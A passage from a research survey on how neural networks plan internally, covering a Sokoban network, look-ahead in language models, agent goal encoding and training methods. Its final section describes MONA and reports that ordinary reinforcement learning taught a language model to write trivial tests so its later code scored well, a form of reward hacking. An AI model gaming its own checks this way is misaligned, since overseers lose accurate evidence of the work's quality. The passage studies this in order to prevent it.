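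They found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more networks trained from different random starting points, so the mechanism isn't an accident of one training run.

### Whether the network searches

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues proposed a strict definition of search, under which a network must compare several complete or partial plans and select the one with the highest predicted value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not do this. They had found no sign that it holds several plans at once, and a probe for the value of each plan gave no interpretable results. The network also did not need more thinking time on the levels where A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine more positions.

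The later work revises part of this account. In a level with two equally good routes, both are active from the first tick and compete until one suppresses the other. The network therefore holds several partial plans at once and selects between them. It also rejects routes that run into walls, which is a simple kind of evaluation.

The remaining question is whether the network selects the plan with the highest value. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* likens the strength of activation along a route to an estimate of the route's value, but reports an experiment that is evidence against a close match. Every move lowers the score, so a shorter route is worth more. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two nearly finished plans, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one because its activation arrived more strongly.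 When they left the longer route three squares short, the network chose the shorter one. It normally prefers short routes only because they connect sooner.

The network searches in the loose sense, since it explores alternatives that compete with each other. No one has shown that it meets the strict definition, because it compares routes by how soon and how strongly they connect, which only roughly tracks their value. The DRC also spreads possible routes across a single map of the board, whereas Leela's tree search works out a complete position after each move.

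The 2025 paper goes further and claims that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. The claim is reasonable if a preference for routes that connect boxes to targets counts as a goal, but it depends on the same loose comparison between activation and value. The goal is also almost exactly the one that training rewarded, so the example gives little evidence about whether a network would plan toward something its designers did not want.

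### Gaps in the explanation

DRC(3,3) has 1.29 million parameters, about 0.8 million of them in the final stage that chooses a move. Gemma-2-2B is more than a thousand times larger. Even for a network as small as DRC(3,3), the explanation is incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. They also don't know how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another, which it sometimes does to save steps. Moving the player by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can also make the network switch to a different plan for no apparent reason.

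The mechanism has limits that a textbook search algorithm would not have. On simple zigzag levels, the network succeeds up to a size of 15 by 15 squares and fails on anything larger, however long it waits. The activation fades as a route gets longer, so on larger levels the two ends of the route never meet. Taufeeque and colleagues used their explanation to extend the limit to 25 by 25, by multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2. This repair is good evidence that the explanation is broadly right.

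Sokoban also suits this network unusually well. The game takes place on a grid, a push affects only nearby squares, and the DRC stores its activations in the same layout. The blog post on Bush and colleagues' work suggests this match let the network learn an implicit model of its environment. Other networks may plan by different means or not at all.

Recurrence does not seem essential for representing a plan. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained an ordinary convolutional network with no memory between moves and no extra ticks. A probe predicted its future box movements with an F1 score of 84.5%, about as well as for the DRC, and the plan became more accurate over the first few layers of a single forward pass. This network solved fewer levels than the DRC, and they did not trace its mechanism or establish that it searches. But both networks represented moves far in advance without a planner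 module, so leaving one out of a design does not ensure that a network will not plan.

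## Planning ahead inside language models

The chess and Sokoban networks each learned a single game with fixed rules and a clear goal. Most modules in today's agents are language models, which learn to predict text, and text rarely has one correct continuation that researchers could look for inside the network. Researchers have therefore mostly studied small cases where a later word restricts the words before it, such as rhymes and the choice between "a" and "an". Language models look ahead in some of these cases, but often by only a word or two, and studies of very similar poems have reached conflicting conclusions.

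### What counts as planning a word

Suppose that a probe can read a word from a language model's activations several tokens before the model writes it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that this decodability is not enough to show planning. If a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict many of the later numbers, but the model only has to add two each time. Hanna and Ameisen instead look for an internal representation of a later word or concept t that meets two conditions, given an input of n tokens:

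- **Forward planning.** The representation causes the model to write t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1.
- **Backward planning.** The representation also causes the model to write words before t that make t fit.

One test sentence begins "Someone who handles financial records is", and the expected ending is "an accountant". If a probe finds "accountant" in the activations at "is", the word is decodable. If erasing that representation makes the model name a different job, the model was planning forward. For backward planning, the erasure must also make "an" less likely, because "an" is right only if the next word starts with a vowel sound.

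One condition can hold without the other when the expected ending is "a biologist". Most English nouns take "a", so a model can write "a" before it has selected a noun. A representation of "biologist" could then determine the noun without affecting the article.

Decodability therefore shows only prediction, while backward planning is a form of look-ahead. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a researcher who worked on a study of Claude gives a similar example, "An astronomer", and calls it "very, very small scale planning".

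### One word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion (B) parameters. All five wrote "a" in more than 80% of the sentences that needed it. Only the 14B model did as well with "an". The two smallest models always wrote "a", and the 4B and 8B models fell in between.

The smaller models could work out the later word but failed to fit the earlier one to it. Another test sentence was "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which should continue with "is 1". Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could calculate the answer but still produced phrases like "there are 1 dog".

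To see how the 14B model succeeds, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate one part of each layer using sparse features. At the word "is", they found active features for "accountant", which strengthened other features that promote "an". When they set the features for the planned word to zero, the model correctly chose "an" less often. When they multiplied these features by five in sentences where a model had failed, it did much better. This worked even in the 4B and 8B models, so those models have part of the mechanism. Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a", and boosting random features did not help.

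Boosting the direction for "accountant" might promote "an" without any intermediate step, simply because the two words have similar directions. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by boosting the planning features while holding all other features fixed. The effect became much weaker, and boosting did harm as often as it helped, so the features for the article seem to be needed.

They also considered whether the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit, like a long word split into several tokens. They answered that the model also plans in "there is 1 dog left", where this is much less plausible. That is reasonable, but in both cases the plan reaches only one word past the word it affects.

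### A whole line ahead in Claude

The best-known evidence of a longer plan comes from an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in which Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet. They found features for two possible rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break before the second line, though they had expected the model to improvise and pick a rhyme at the end of that line. They could affect the final word by changing these features at the line break, but not at other tokens.

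The "rabbit" features also influenced the words in between, which meets the condition for backward planning. They strengthened features that are active before phrases such as "like a". This helps explain why the model wrote that the man's hunger "was like a starving rabbit".

To measure how well such plans can be controlled, Lindsey and colleagues inserted the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases, and often rewrote the rest of the line to fit. For example, after a first line about the moon's gentle light, it originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In one near miss, inserting "rabbit" into a poem about rain produced a line that ended in "a timid hare".

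The 70% figure measures how often researchers could impose a plan, not how often the model makes one itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Their tools may have missed some features, or the model may not always plan. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) add in *What's the plan?* that the evidence of backward planning is a few persuasive examples from a closed model, so outsiders cannot reproduce it.

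### Couplets in open models

Hanna and Ameisen repeated the test on Qwen3 with 985 first lines. The 14B model completed about 60% of them with an exact rhyme. They then suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened the features for a different rhyme. In the larger models, this produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so these models planned ahead to some extent.

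To test for backward planning, they compared the second line the model had written normally with the one it had written under steering. They removed the last word from each and had the model complete both while steering it toward the new rhyme. If the steered line had been leading up to that rhyme, the model should have produced the rhyme more often when completing that line. It did so about equally often with both lines. Steering had changed the words in the middle of the line, but the new words did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the old ones.

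The features suggest why. The larger Qwen3 models do little planning when they begin the second line, and look up the rhyme near its end. At that point, features for "near the end of a line of poetry" become active and make the model attend back to the end of the first line, where it has stored the sound to match. In a few exceptions, a feature for "night" was already active before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened such features in ordinary stories, the larger models sometimes produced a whole phrase that suited the feature's word, such as "had a recurring dream".

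In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui mainly examined whether a model stores the rhyme in advance or looks it up later. They compared two positions, the last word of the first line and the line break. If the last word is "fright", replacing its activation with that of "fear" should change the rhyme in any model that looks back at this word, whether or not it planned anything. The line break contains no word to rhyme with, so if a change there alters the rhyme, the model must have gathered information about the rhyme before starting the second line. Even then, that information may be only a sound to match, not a word the model has chosen.

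Ma and Rui first trained probes to predict the rhyming word. In the largest model of each of three families (Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B), the probes did clearly better at the line break than at the first word of the second line. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 models of up to 8B parameters, there was no clear difference. As a control, they trained probes on general text. These predicted a token eight places ahead, about the average distance to the rhyming word, no better than word frequencies alone. The rhyme information is therefore specific to the poem.

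Activation patching gave different results. They used five pairs of prompts, each with first lines ending in different sounds, patched activations between the prompts in each pair, and generated 20 completions each time. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break at layer 33 produced the other rhyme in 63% of completions (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). In every other model they tested, patching the line break had little or no effect, while patching the last word worked well in all but the smallest. In Gemma-3-12B, patching all layers at once changed the rhyme in 90% of completions when they patched the last word and in none when they patched the line break.

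In Gemma-3-27B, the influence on the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break at around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced most of this shift to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. They recorded these heads' output at the line break when only the last word's activation was changed, then inserted that output into an otherwise normal run. This changed the rhyme in 57% of completions, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation. No single head had a measurable effect. The 90% is a rough estimate because the experiment used only five pairs of prompts.

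### Planning and improvisation in the same model

Nainani and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B the carrot couplet that Claude had completed with "rabbit". Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but they found no sign that it had planned this. To count as planning in their test, suppressing a feature for a specific later word has to remove that word and change both the next token and at least one token in between. In the couplet, the features that promoted "habit" affected the output only just before the model wrote the word. Other active features represented sounds such as "et" and the idea of compulsion, as in "had to grab". The model seems to have combined these at the last moment.

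In short programming tasks, the same model sometimes did plan. Besides the comma in the sorting program, Nainani and colleagues describe a task about tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid. The model solved it with the formula n(n+1)(n+2)/6. As the model wrote the first bracket, a feature promoted the "2" that appears later in the formula. When they suppressed this feature, the model wrote a function that calls itself, and gave wrong answers.

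This example suggests that the test may count features that are not part of a plan. The earliest feature counted as part of the plan is in the first layer, at the word "find" in the task description. The activation there reflects only the text up to that word, which probably did not yet say which number to find. Suppressing the feature clearly changed the program, but a feature at that position can hardly contain a plan for the formula.

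The model also switched between planning and improvising from one token to the next, so describing a whole model as a planner would be misleading. Nainani and colleagues compared the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B with its base model. The base model did as well as the tuned version on tasks that the tuned version solved by improvising. It did worse on tasks that involved planning, though it still showed some planning. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning improved a planning ability that the base model already had.

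### The claim that planning is universal

Maar and colleagues ran a simpler test on 23 open models with 1B to 32B parameters. They averaged a model's activations over lines ending in one sound, such as the "ick" in "sick", and over lines ending in another, such as the "ain" in "pain". They then added 1.5 times the difference between the averages to the activations at a single token at the end of a new line. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed.

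They also tested whether the words in the second line lead up to its rhyme. They took lines such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removed the last word, and gave the model the rest without the first line of the couplet, so only the remaining words could point to the missing one. All 23 models produced a word with the right sound more often than chance. For lines written under steering, the models produced the sound steered toward at similar rates. For example, Gemma-2-9B normally completed one line as "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered toward the sound in "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", where "golden" already suggests the ending.

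Maar and colleagues also asked questions whose answers took "a" or "an", such as "a heart" and "an eye". Steering the models toward a different answer at the end of the question shifted the choice of article, again in all 23 models. They conclude that implicit planning is a "universal mechanism" that exists even in models with 1B parameters.

This conclusion is too strong if it means that models generally plan a line from its beginning. A word like "golden" can make "light" likely even if the model started planning for "light" only one word earlier. The test shows that some words lead up to the rhyme, but not how far ahead the model started planning. Maar and colleagues also found that rhyming and answering questions rely mostly on different attention heads, so "universal" can't mean that a single planning mechanism serves both.

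### Why the couplet results disagree

| Study | Models | Where the researchers intervened | Did the rhyme change? | Did earlier words lead up to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Line break | In 70% of cases | Yes, in their examples |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, up to 14B | End of first line | About 40% in the larger models | No strong sign |
| Ma and Rui | Three families, up to 70B | Last word and line break | At the line break, only in Gemma-3-27B | Not tested |
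| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Active features at each earlier token | Only just before the rhyme | No |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, up to 32B | Mainly the last word | In most models, about as often as they normally rhyme | Yes, more often than chance |

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as planning. Steering the last word of the first line may do little more than change the word the model has to rhyme with, so it can work even in models that look up the rhyme later. The studies' results agree more closely at the line break. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect there only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B, and Gemma-3-27B is also the one exception Ma and Rui found.

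The tests for backward planning differ too. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in the context and continued to steer the model toward the new rhyme while it completed the second line. The first line and the steering could each have hidden a small contribution from the words in between. Maar and colleagues removed both, which made such a contribution easier to detect. The two results are compatible if most models prepare for a rhyme only weakly and only over the last few words, which also fits the "in the night" features in Qwen3.

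Some studies looked for a plan for a particular word, and others for a plan for a sound. A model that represents only the "-ight" sound a line has to end in would pass Maar and colleagues' test but fail Nainani and colleagues' test, which requires a feature for a specific word. Gemma-2-2B had features for the right sounds, so it may have planned the sound but not the word. The results for "a" and "an" seem to conflict because the studies used different measures. Hanna and Ameisen counted how often a model chose the right article, while Maar and colleagues counted any shift in the right direction, which can occur even in a model that nearly always writes "a".

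Models also differ in how they plan. Size matters within a family, but it does not explain why the line break matters in Gemma-3-27B and not in Llama-3.1-70B, which has more than twice as many parameters. Nobody has identified which difference in design or training is responsible. A developer therefore cannot infer how a model plans from its size or from results on another family.

### From a rhyme to an agent's actions

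Planning a rhyme is very different from planning an agent's actions. The model writes the rhyme itself a few tokens later, and nothing in the outside world can interfere. An agent that emails several venues and then books one has to anticipate, over many forward passes, replies that it does not control. The couplet results show that a language model can use an internal representation of something later in the text to choose what it writes now, but not that it can do the same with the consequences of an action.

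Researchers can study longer plans by using puzzles whose length they control. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) gave models a network of points with several equally long paths leading from a starting point. The model is given the connections and a target at the end of one path, and has to name the first point on that path. All the paths look alike near the start, so the model has to trace the connections, and it must do this without writing anything down.

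A small network trained from scratch learned to handle three-step paths. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps after fine-tuning, and GPT-5.4, with its written reasoning switched off, reached seven after seeing a few examples. These figures are generous, because a model only had to do detectably better than guessing for at least one number of paths. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the steps, the models solved 20-step puzzles after just 20 training updates. The limits for models that don't write out the steps partly reflect how they were trained, since other researchers have got small networks to about 15 steps by including easier puzzles in the training.

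So larger models can look several steps ahead in a single forward pass, but far less well than when they write out their steps. Seven steps would still be enough to matter in an agent. MAP's scaffold, for example, searched only two moves ahead at a time in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. But the path puzzles repeat one simple operation, and the prompt lists every connection, while an agent often has to work out what its actions lead to.

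*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B acting as an agent. The model moved through small mazes toward a goal, reasoning in text before it acted. The researchers trained a decoder to predict the next ten actions from the model's activations. Before the model had written any reasoning, the decoder predicted the first action correctly in 41.5% of cases and all of the first five in 7.3%. Random guessing would get five in a row right only 0.1% of the time, but it is a weak baseline because a route through a maze often continues in the same direction.

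After the model had reasoned in text, its first action became easier to decode, with 66.5% correct, while longer sequences became harder. Reasoning may shift what the model's activations encode from the whole route to the next step. Arghal and colleagues also patched in activations from mazes where the agent or the goal was in a different place. Patching a single layer did not change what the agent did, and only patching all layers at once had an effect. They have not shown that the later actions they decoded influence the present one.

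Even a plan an agent has written out may leave only a brief trace in its activations. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) measured this trace in 80 simulated household tasks and found that it was about a quarter as strong at the agent's second action as at its first. An agent may still follow a plan after the trace has faded, because it can reread the text.

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, found evidence of such re-reading in the coding model Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B. They gave it lists of two to four subtasks, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome, and had it program them in order. Before the model started on the next subtask, they could generate a description of it from the outputs of 122 attention heads. At the indentation of the new line, three tokens ahead, the description was at least partly right in more than 90% of cases, as judged by another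 language model. When they copied the same outputs into a program in a different language, the model carried out the subtask there in about 87% of cases. The outputs therefore affect what the model does, and they specify the operation rather than the exact code.

The subtask remained readable while the model wrote the code for it, often for more than 30 tokens. Passing the goal from token to token can't alone explain this, because each transfer in this kind of model uses up a layer. The goal became readable only after layer 40 of 64, which would leave enough layers for 24 tokens at most. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps rereading the goal in the prompt and comparing it with the code written so far. To test this, they changed only what a larger set of 250 heads read from the task list. The model then switched to the subtask from the other list in about 94% of cases.

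This supports part of what critics of language agents argued, that a model does not need to store a plan if it can derive it again from its context. The result is also encouraging for readable plans, because in these tasks the prompt text largely determined what the model did next. But the user had written down every subtask, so the experiment does not show how a model would maintain a goal that appears nowhere in its context. The subtasks were also independent, so the model had no reason to do one for the sake of a later one. An agent that plans its actions has to take some steps for the sake of later ones, such as asking for prices so that it can choose a hall.

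## How training moves planning into a module

The networks in the last three sections learned to look ahead under different kinds of training. Leela's network learned to match the results of a search, the Sokoban network learned from its score, and language models learn mostly by predicting the next word. Developers of modular agents can use all three kinds of training, sometimes on the same module. A module may therefore learn to do part of the planner's work even though no one assigned that work to it.

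### Copying a search into a network

DeepMind's program AlphaZero, presented in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), learns board games by playing against itself. A tree search guided by a network chooses every move. For each position, the program records what share of the search's visits went to each move and, after the game, the result. The network then trains to predict both from the position. Leela's network learns from the same two targets, as Sandmann and colleagues describe.

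*Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) gives the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For one position, it is

l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and v is the value head's prediction of it. π(a) is the share of the search's visits that went to move a, and p(a) is the probability the policy head gives that move. The last term grows with the size of the network's parameters θ and is meant to prevent overfitting, according to *Learning to Play* (2026).

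The middle term moves planning into the network, because it is smallest when the policy head's probabilities equal the search's visit shares. Suppose a player has three legal moves. The network prefers a quiet move, but the search finds that a sacrifice wins and gives it 70 of 100 visits. The network computes a score for each move and converts the scores into probabilities. Each training step changes a move's score in proportion to π(a) − p(a). If the step size is 1 and training acts directly on the scores, the probabilities change like this:

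| | Quiet move | Capture | Sacrifice | Middle term of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network before training | 70% | 25% | 5% | 2.31 |
| Search's visits (the target) | 20% | 10% | 70% | |
| Network after one step | 58% | 29% | 13% | 1.66 |
| Network after three steps | 35% | 23% | 41% | 0.97 |

With more steps, the network would approach the search's shares and the term would approach its minimum of 0.80. (The capture gains at first only because the quiet move loses so much.)

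The target contains three percentages but none of the lines of play behind them. The loss depends only on how closely the network matches those percentages, not on whether it looks ahead to do so. Leela's network did look ahead in the experiments by Jenner and colleagues.

The search improves on the network's suggestions by concentrating its visits on the moves with the highest values. Once the network has learned those preferences, the next search starts from better suggestions and can find further improvements, which become the next training target.

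### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how far a trained network can replace search. They had the chess engine Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in the positions from 10 million Lichess games, which would have taken a single machine about 8,864 days. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these 15 billion evaluations. To play, the network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and chooses the move with the highest estimate.

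| Player | Searches during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on Stockfish's evaluations | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, policy head only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, as used for the training data | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data, so the network can't have memorised the answers. But it is rated 412 points below its teacher and would score only about 9% in games between them. Ruoss and colleagues measured how well the network plays, not how it chooses moves, so their results alone don't show that it looks ahead.

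*Chessformer* (2026) goes further in the same direction with a 191-million-parameter network that learned from Leela to play without search. Its developers also put the network into the full Leela engine, which then won several elite computer tournaments against fields that included Stockfish. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) points out that a network trained to copy a player that searches makes different moves when it plays alone, and so reaches positions unlike those in its training games. The paper proposes training the network on games it plays without search and rewarding it for winning them. This creates a direct incentive for the network to do within a forward pass whatever the search used to do for it, but does not show that the network learns to look further ahead.

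Search still improves play a great deal in chess. The program in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) is rated 1,658 when it plays from its policy alone and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move.

### Search trees written as text

The network in *Amortized Planning* leaves no readable record of its reasoning, but *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) moved a search into a language model in a way that keeps the reasoning readable. The 2.7-billion-parameter model learned from text records of board games to track the position, list legal moves and estimate their values.

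They first used the model in an external search. With 2,000 simulations per move, its estimated chess rating rose from 2923 to 3209, even though the model itself predicted the position after each move. They then trained the model on search trees written out as text, up to three moves deep, so that it could carry out the search in a single call. It wrote a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions, and it played better when they requested larger trees. In one position, the model first preferred a losing move, then wrote out its three best candidates one step further and found the only winning move.

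In a modular agent, ordinary code selects which branches to explore when the search is external, while the model selects them when it is internal. With internal search, people have to trust that the tree the model writes is the reason for its move.

That trust may be misplaced. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) examined language models that reason in text while playing four-in-a-row. The models wrote out deep lines of play, but a simple model that ignored those lines best predicted their moves. Training on complete search trees, which these models did not receive, might tie the move more closely to the tree. *TSLM* (Kim, Doo and Seo, 2026) uses such training, with both successful and failed branches, to replace the separate calls that an external search requires.

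### How much planning helps during training

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested whether a trained agent still needs its planner. They used MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own world model and searches with it. Search can help MuZero in three ways. It can provide better targets for the policy, choose better actions during training (and so produce better data to learn from), and choose actions after training. The researchers turned these uses on and off in eight tasks, including Sokoban, a small version of Go, two Atari games and simulated robots. A score of 0% corresponds to a random network and 100% to the full system.

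| Use of the tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None, only one step of look-ahead for the targets | 46.7% |
| Only to compute targets | 68.5% |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these, but no search after training | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and search after training | 100% |

Most of the benefit therefore came from planning during training, and the trained policy kept it when the search was removed. Searching after training made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. Looking only two steps ahead during training was enough for reasonable results, even in Sokoban and Go.

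These results do not show that the policy had learned to plan internally. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that many popular test environments, perhaps even Sokoban, do not require sophisticated reasoning. If so, a policy could score well without planning. The large gain from search in chess shows that how much search helps depends on the task.

The searches an agent runs during training matter for guardrails. If developers restrict the agent's search only after training, its policy will already have learned from unrestricted searches. An agent that then acts directly from this policy, as in LeCun's Mode-1, keeps much of what those searches found but skips the check on predicted states.

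### Credit for the final result

A module can also learn to plan without a search to copy, as the Sokoban network did. In a modular agent, reward for the final result can reach every module that is still training. A common method, the policy gradient, changes the parameters in proportion to

R · Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t),

where R is the reward for the whole run and the sum covers every output a_t that a trained module produced in a situation s_t. The gradient ∇ gives the direction that makes each output more likely. After a successful run, training therefore strengthens all of these outputs, whether or not the modules kept to their roles.

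Suppose an agent has to choose between a noisy hall for $300 and a quiet one for $400. Its world model predicts prices, and its evaluator picks the cheapest option. Users are happier with the quiet hall. If developers train the world model on user satisfaction, it may learn to predict a price of $450 for the noisy hall. The agent then picks the quiet hall, but the world model now does part of the evaluator's job, and its predictions will mislead anyone who reads them.

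MuZero's training allows something similar. All parts of the system are trained together to reduce the total error in predicted rewards, values and policies over several imagined steps. The world model isn't separately trained to predict the next observation. Its internal states only have to be useful for predicting rewards, values and the search's choices, so training encourages it to encode which actions are good as well as what they lead to. When Hamrick and colleagues also trained it to reconstruct observations, its predictions became slightly more accurate and the agent behaved much as before. That is mildly encouraging for developers who want a world model to do little more than predict.

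Joint training can also make modules depend on each other. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's tree search with a breadth-first search, which tries all actions regardless of what the policy suggests. Performance collapsed, even when they also replaced the learned world model with an exact simulator. The value estimates were apparently unreliable for actions that the policy rarely chooses. A module that works well with one planner may therefore fail with another.

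### Why predicting the next word gives weak pressure to plan

Language models usually begin by learning to predict the next word in human text. At each point, the model sees the correct text so far, including earlier parts of an answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) show in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* how this can discourage planning.

They used the kind of path puzzle that Xu and colleagues later adopted, but had the model write out the whole path instead of only its first point. If there are five paths with four points each, the first point is hard to predict because the model has to trace the path back from the goal. The other points are easy in training because the correct previous point is already in the text, so the model only has to look up which point comes after it.

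The model soon learns this lookup, which Bachmann and Nagarajan call a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's reactions. A model that guesses the first point and looks up the rest has a loss of log 5 ≈ 1.61 on the first point and almost none on the others. Planning could still reduce its loss, but the easy points no longer help it learn to plan. It would have to learn every step of the backward trace at once, because one wrong step usually makes the answer wrong. With 10 candidate operations for each of five steps, there would be 100,000 combinations to try.

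The researchers trained GPT-style models of two sizes and a Mamba model, which has a different architecture, on up to 200,000 puzzles. All the models fitted the training data, but on new puzzles they were right about as often as random guessing, or 20% of the time with five paths. To check for the cheat, they started the models on a randomly chosen path. The models almost always followed it to the end, whether or not it led to the goal.

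Two changes to the training support this explanation. When the models learned to write the path backwards from the goal, each point was easy to look up, and even small models succeeded. When Bachmann and Nagarajan hid the earlier parts of the answer, the models had to predict all of it from the puzzle alone. Most could not learn the task, but some solved the easier puzzles.

This is still pressure to plan, though it is weak. A model that anticipates "accountant" is better at predicting the "an" before it, and the previous section described models that learned to do this. Bachmann and Nagarajan also conjecture that models trained on novels would write contrived plots, because the ending is easy to predict once the backstory is on the page, but they did not test this.

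Researchers have since looked for training methods that encourage planning. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) trained small networks to predict two tokens at once in a similar puzzle, and they learned to reason backwards from the goal. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a network to predict its own next internal state. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) fed a model's internal states back into it for several steps before it wrote the next token, and trained these steps to predict the tokens that follow. The model did substantially better than ordinary language models on mazes and Sudoku. If methods like this spread, language models will do more of their planning in vectors that nobody can read.

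### Whether reinforcement learning gives more

Next-word prediction doesn't reward a model for the effects of its text. A model that predicts an email to a venue does well if it matches what the human author wrote, even if the venue never replied. Reinforcement learning can reward the model for getting the hall booked. Training can then favor choosing the first email for how it helps later emails succeed, without providing a correct text for the model to match at each step.

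Reinforcement learning therefore plausibly pushes language models harder toward planning, but it is still a hypothesis that it increases planning within a forward pass. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) notes that models trained with rewards for multi-step reasoning have done significantly better than models that only imitate examples. Those gains could come from longer written reasoning, which people can read. Nainani and colleagues found more internal planning in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B than in its base model, but they did not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

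Rewarding the final result also does not solve the learning problem in the path puzzle. A model that guesses among five paths succeeds a fifth of the time, and the reward does not identify which internal step to change. A direct test would be to train copies of one model on the same tasks, some by imitation and others by reinforcement learning, forbid written reasoning, and compare how far later steps influence the present one.

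### Training modules separately

Developers can train a module on a narrower target instead of the final reward. If a world model learns only from recorded observations, its training does not directly reward it for skewing its predictions to produce good choices. In the example of the two halls, the model would learn the actual prices.

Hong, Dragan and Levine (2025), in *Planning without Search*, built an agent with this kind of separation, mainly to save computation. The language model that acts receives no further training. A small separate network, the critic, learns from recorded conversations and tasks to estimate

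Q(s, a, g),

the likelihood of eventually reaching a situation g if the agent follows the idea a in the present situation s. If the agent wants to persuade someone to donate and considers stressing the charity's credibility, the critic might estimate a 40% chance that the person feels reassured and a 30% chance that they find the answer too vague. The language model reads these estimates and revises its idea. Hong and colleagues report better results than with reinforcement learning on the language model itself or with search at decision time.

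Much of this agent's planning has moved into the critic, which predicts distant outcomes in one pass without listing the steps in between. But the critic has a stated purpose, and people can compare its estimates with what happens, which is easier than looking for planning in a module that is supposed to do something else. The language model keeps whatever ability to plan it had before.

### Rewarding one step at a time

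Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose MONA ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"), which keeps reinforcement learning but limits what it teaches. It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through several steps that work together in a way its designers would not want.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the action a_i in situation s_i that maximises

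r(s_i, a_i) + E[Σ_{j>i} γ^{j−i} r(s_j, a_j)],

the present reward plus the expected later rewards, with γ setting how much later ones count. MONA drops the sum and has the agent maximise

r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i).

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is approval from an overseer, who judges how useful the action will be for the rest of the task without seeing how it turns out. The agent can still learn actions that help later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they would help. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, under this rule, an agent choosing an action has no incentive to influence later situations and rewards.

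The first experiment in the MONA paper used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored each test for correctness but ignored whether the tests covered the whole problem. Suppose that simple and thorough tests both earn 0.9, and that the code written afterwards earns 1.0 with simple tests and 0.7 with thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the two scores, so it favours simple tests, which total 1.9, over thorough ones, which total 1.6. MONA trains the test-writing step on the test score alone, which is 0.9 in both cases, so training doesn't push the model towards easier tests.

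The results matched this prediction. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, and code that failed a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the model got a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

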